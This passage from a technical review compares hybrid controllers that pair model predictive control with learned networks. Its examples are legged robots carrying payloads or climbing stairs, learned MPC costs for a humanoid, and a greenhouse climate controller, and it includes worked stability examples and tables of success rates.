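Learning can instead supply information that MPC uses to plan. Suppose a payload pushes the one-variable plant by d at every step, and a network estimates the push as e. The controller can then use u = 1.2x + e, and the loop follows x_next = 0.3x + d − e. If the estimate is always within 0.07 of d, the deviation settles within 0.1. MPC can still apply a limit on the state, but the guarantee is weaker because the real state can exceed the predicted one by the error in the estimate. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can tighten the limit to allow for it, but that error is usually unknown for a neural network.

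*A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds two neural networks to model predictive control (MPC) on the Unitree Go1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. The MPC treats the robot as a single rigid body, and a simple rule places the feet. One network, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts where and when each foot lands. The other, trained on 10 million simulated examples, estimates the acceleration that the MPC's equations miss. The MPC adds this estimate to its model and holds it constant for the next tenth of a second.

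During training, the simulated robot carried up to 5 kilograms on its trunk. The researchers then put 6 kilograms on the real robot's head. With MPC alone, the robot could not keep its balance. With the corrected model it could, but it began to sway and fell when they disturbed it. With both networks, it stayed up.

In another test outside the training conditions, the researchers attached 3-kilogram payloads to the legs on the robot's right side and compared the hybrid with a policy trained without MPC. Both had followed the commanded speed well without the payloads. With them, the policy tracked speed much worse, while the hybrid's tracking hardly changed. The researchers report no error figures or number of repeated trials for this test, and they did not include plain MPC. So neither hardware test compares all three controllers in the same conditions.

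Their simulations do. The robot had to walk and turn on rough ground under very heavy loads, after training with a load setting of up to 1.8 times its mass. These are the success rates over 100 runs:

| Load setting, relative to robot's mass | MPC | MPC that fits its own errors | Learned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 41% | 39% | 59% | 76% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 74% |
| 2.25 | 0% | 14% | 28% | 58% |

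The third column gives results for an MPC that estimated its model's errors from recent measurements instead of using a network. Under the heaviest load, it did better than plain MPC but far worse than the hybrid, so correcting the equations alone was not enough. Improving only the footsteps was not enough either, since a version with just the footstep network succeeded 72% of the time under the middle load and never under the heaviest.

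The learned policy's success rate overstates how well it performed. Kim and colleagues report that it often stayed upright by not following the speed command, and its speed error was about 0.8, against 0.2 for the hybrid. They trained it with the same network size and settings as the hybrid's footstep network, including only 100 simulated robots at a time, but a policy that has to produce the whole movement may need a larger network and more training.

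### Learning the settings and the costs

Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, let a policy adjust MPC's model, its step timing and the path of the swinging foot. They argue that this is safer than adding a correction to MPC's output, because the policy acts before the optimisation and MPC still enforces its limits on contact forces. But if MPC assumes more friction than the floor provides, the foot can slip even when the planned forces satisfy those limits.

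In simulation, a two-legged robot was tested on stairs with 10-centimetre steps that it did not sense in advance. A hybrid of model predictive control (MPC) and a trained policy succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 15% for a policy trained without MPC and 1% for MPC alone. On the slipperiest floor, the hybrid succeeded in 74% of runs and MPC alone in 5%. The training terrain included both the stairs and the slippery floor.

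Most of the gain on stairs came from adjusting the path of the foot. A version that changed only this path succeeded in 74% of runs, while a version that changed only the model and the timing succeeded in 2%. Under plain MPC, the robot lifted its feet by 10 centimetres, exactly the height of the steps. An engineer would surely try a higher lift before training a network, but Kamohara and colleagues do not report that test.

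Engineers can also learn MPC's costs from recorded runs. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded state and adds up the costs that followed on the robot. It then feeds the recorded commands into MPC's model and adds up the predicted costs over MPC's short horizon, including the terminal cost. The algorithm adjusts the costs and the model until the two totals agree. It doesn't have to solve the MPC problem during training, which saves a great deal of computation.

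For the one-variable plant, fitting the terminal cost to recorded runs recovers the value that LQR derives from the equations. Under u = 1.2x, a run that starts at x = 1 has a total cost of 4. The first step costs 2.2 + 1.44 = 3.64 and leaves the plant at 0.3, so the remaining cost is 0.36. A one-step prediction with terminal cost sx² matches the total if 0.09s = 0.36, which gives s = 4. The recorded runs don't have to come from a good controller. Data from the sluggish rule u = 0.6x would give an s of about 13.5, and MPC with that terminal cost would use u = 1.4x, which costs only 5% more than the optimum.

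Learned costs can also make MPC unstable. If fitting reduced the terminal penalty s to 0.4 times the penalty on effort, below the 0.5 that one-step MPC needs for stability here, the deviation would grow by 7% per step even if the optimiser found the exact minimum every time. The usual stability proof still holds if the costs stay fixed after training, the model is exact, and the terminal cost still falls fast enough under some simple backup rule. The proof doesn't directly apply when a network changes the model at every step, as in the designs for legged robots, because the remainder of the previous plan may no longer be valid under the new model.

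Cai and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, their fitting procedure converges to a point where small changes no longer improve the match. The proof does not guarantee that the robot stays upright. In simulation, their humanoid walked and withstood disturbances better than it did with manually tuned costs.

### Choosing between two plans

In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026), van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues tested a controller that compares plans using a tomato greenhouse model with 27 state variables. The controller sets the heating, lamps, carbon dioxide, vents and screens every five minutes. Its score is the value of the fruit minus running costs and penalties for an unsuitable climate. Heating costs money immediately, but fruit takes weeks to develop, so a controller that plans only a short time ahead saves energy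 and grows very little fruit.

At each step, the software simulates what a trained policy would do over the next hour. MPC starts from the policy's plan and searches for a better one that ends close to where the policy's plan ends. The software scores both plans with the same formula and carries out the first command of the plan that scores better.

By construction, the chosen plan never has a lower predicted score than the policy's plan, however badly the policy was trained. This guarantee applies to the actual score only if the model and the weather forecast are right, and it covers only the next hour. It does not show that the control loop is stable or that performance over the whole day will be better.

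In the one-variable plant, a selector with a short-sighted score can choose badly. At x = 3, the flat law gives u = 1.2 and LQR gives u = 3.6. If the score counts only the present deviation and effort, the cost is 21.2 for the flat law and 32.8 for LQR, so the selector picks the flat law, which lets x grow. Including the terminal cost 4x² raises the totals to 64.8 and 36, and the selector picks LQR.

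On the single day whose weather the policy had trained on, plain MPC scored about −0.03, the policy 0.194 and the hybrid 0.196. When the van Laatum team removed the selection step and always used MPC's plan, the hybrid's score fell to 0.172. It still kept about nine-tenths of its lead over plain MPC, because the policy was still guiding MPC through the end point and the starting guess. The team attributes most of the gain to selecting the learned plan, but selection was only one of the ways that plan improved the controller. Selection mainly helped when MPC returned a plan worse than its starting guess, which sometimes happened because the team had loosened the solver's tolerances to save time.

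A test on unseen weather used another policy, trained on spring days from 2013 to 2018, and 25 spring days from other years. The hybrid beat both the policy and MPC on all 25 days, by averages of 0.048 and 0.156 respectively. It earned as much from fruit as the policy did, but spent 27% less on heating and 12% less on lamps, and it kept the humidity within limits more often. The learned plan won more often on sunny days, when growth mattered most, and MPC's plan did so on humid days.

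These results are close to a best case. Both MPC and the policy received perfect weather forecasts, the controller had access to every state variable, and MPC's model was identical to the simulated greenhouse. Each policy came from a single training seed, and each test lasted one day. The model also counts growth as saleable fruit immediately. Plain MPC was a weak baseline because it planned one hour ahead and gave no value to anything after that. Older greenhouse controllers first calculate a value for crop growth over the whole season, then use it in a short-horizon optimiser. Van Laatum and colleagues leave a comparison with that method to future work.

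### Where the trade-off goes

The table compares each hybrid with the two pure designs. "Model" means the model-driven controller alone and "policy" the learned one alone.

| Study | In training conditions | Outside training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yonezawa and colleagues, simulation | Behind the model on average, ahead at the extremes; ahead of the policy | Not tested |
| Yonezawa and colleagues, bench | – | Ahead of both, with effects the simulator probably lacked |
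| Jeon and colleagues, simulation | Ahead of the model; similar speed range to the policy | Ahead of the model; policy not reported |
| Kim and colleagues, simulation | Ahead of both | Ahead of both |
| Kim and colleagues, robot | Level with the policy | Ahead of each in a separate test |
| Kamohara and colleagues, simulation | Ahead of both on stairs | Not tested |
| van Laatum and colleagues, simulation | Ahead of the model; level with the policy | Ahead of both on unseen weather |

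Hybrid controllers did well in these tests, including those outside training conditions. But most of the unfamiliar conditions differed only moderately from training, such as a heavier load or another spring season in the same country. The researchers who built the hybrids also chose the baselines, and in most of the studies at least one baseline had an obvious disadvantage.

Hybrid controllers shift the trade-off between predictability and performance more than they remove it. A tight limit on the network's correction gives the engineer a small region to which the plant must return, but it also prevents the network from fixing a large error in the model. A loose limit, or none, allows larger gains but leaves the engineer dependent on tests of the network again. A hybrid can also fail through either of its parts. Jeon and colleagues chose how to combine torques partly so that the network's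 output would still make sense if MPC's solution diverged.

Hybrids do seem to keep the ability to adjust the controller after training. Jeon and colleagues raised the robot's feet by changing one number. Kim and colleagues tested nine combinations of MPC cost weights, and their hybrid performed consistently while plain MPC's results varied widely. An engineer can't make such a change to a purely learned policy unless its designers provided an input for it.

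None of these experiments measured the trade-off directly. To do that, researchers would have to train the same hybrid with several limits on its correction, then compare the performance gain and the size of the guaranteed region at each limit. Yonezawa and colleagues describe the limit as a setting that trades one for the other, but they tested only one design.
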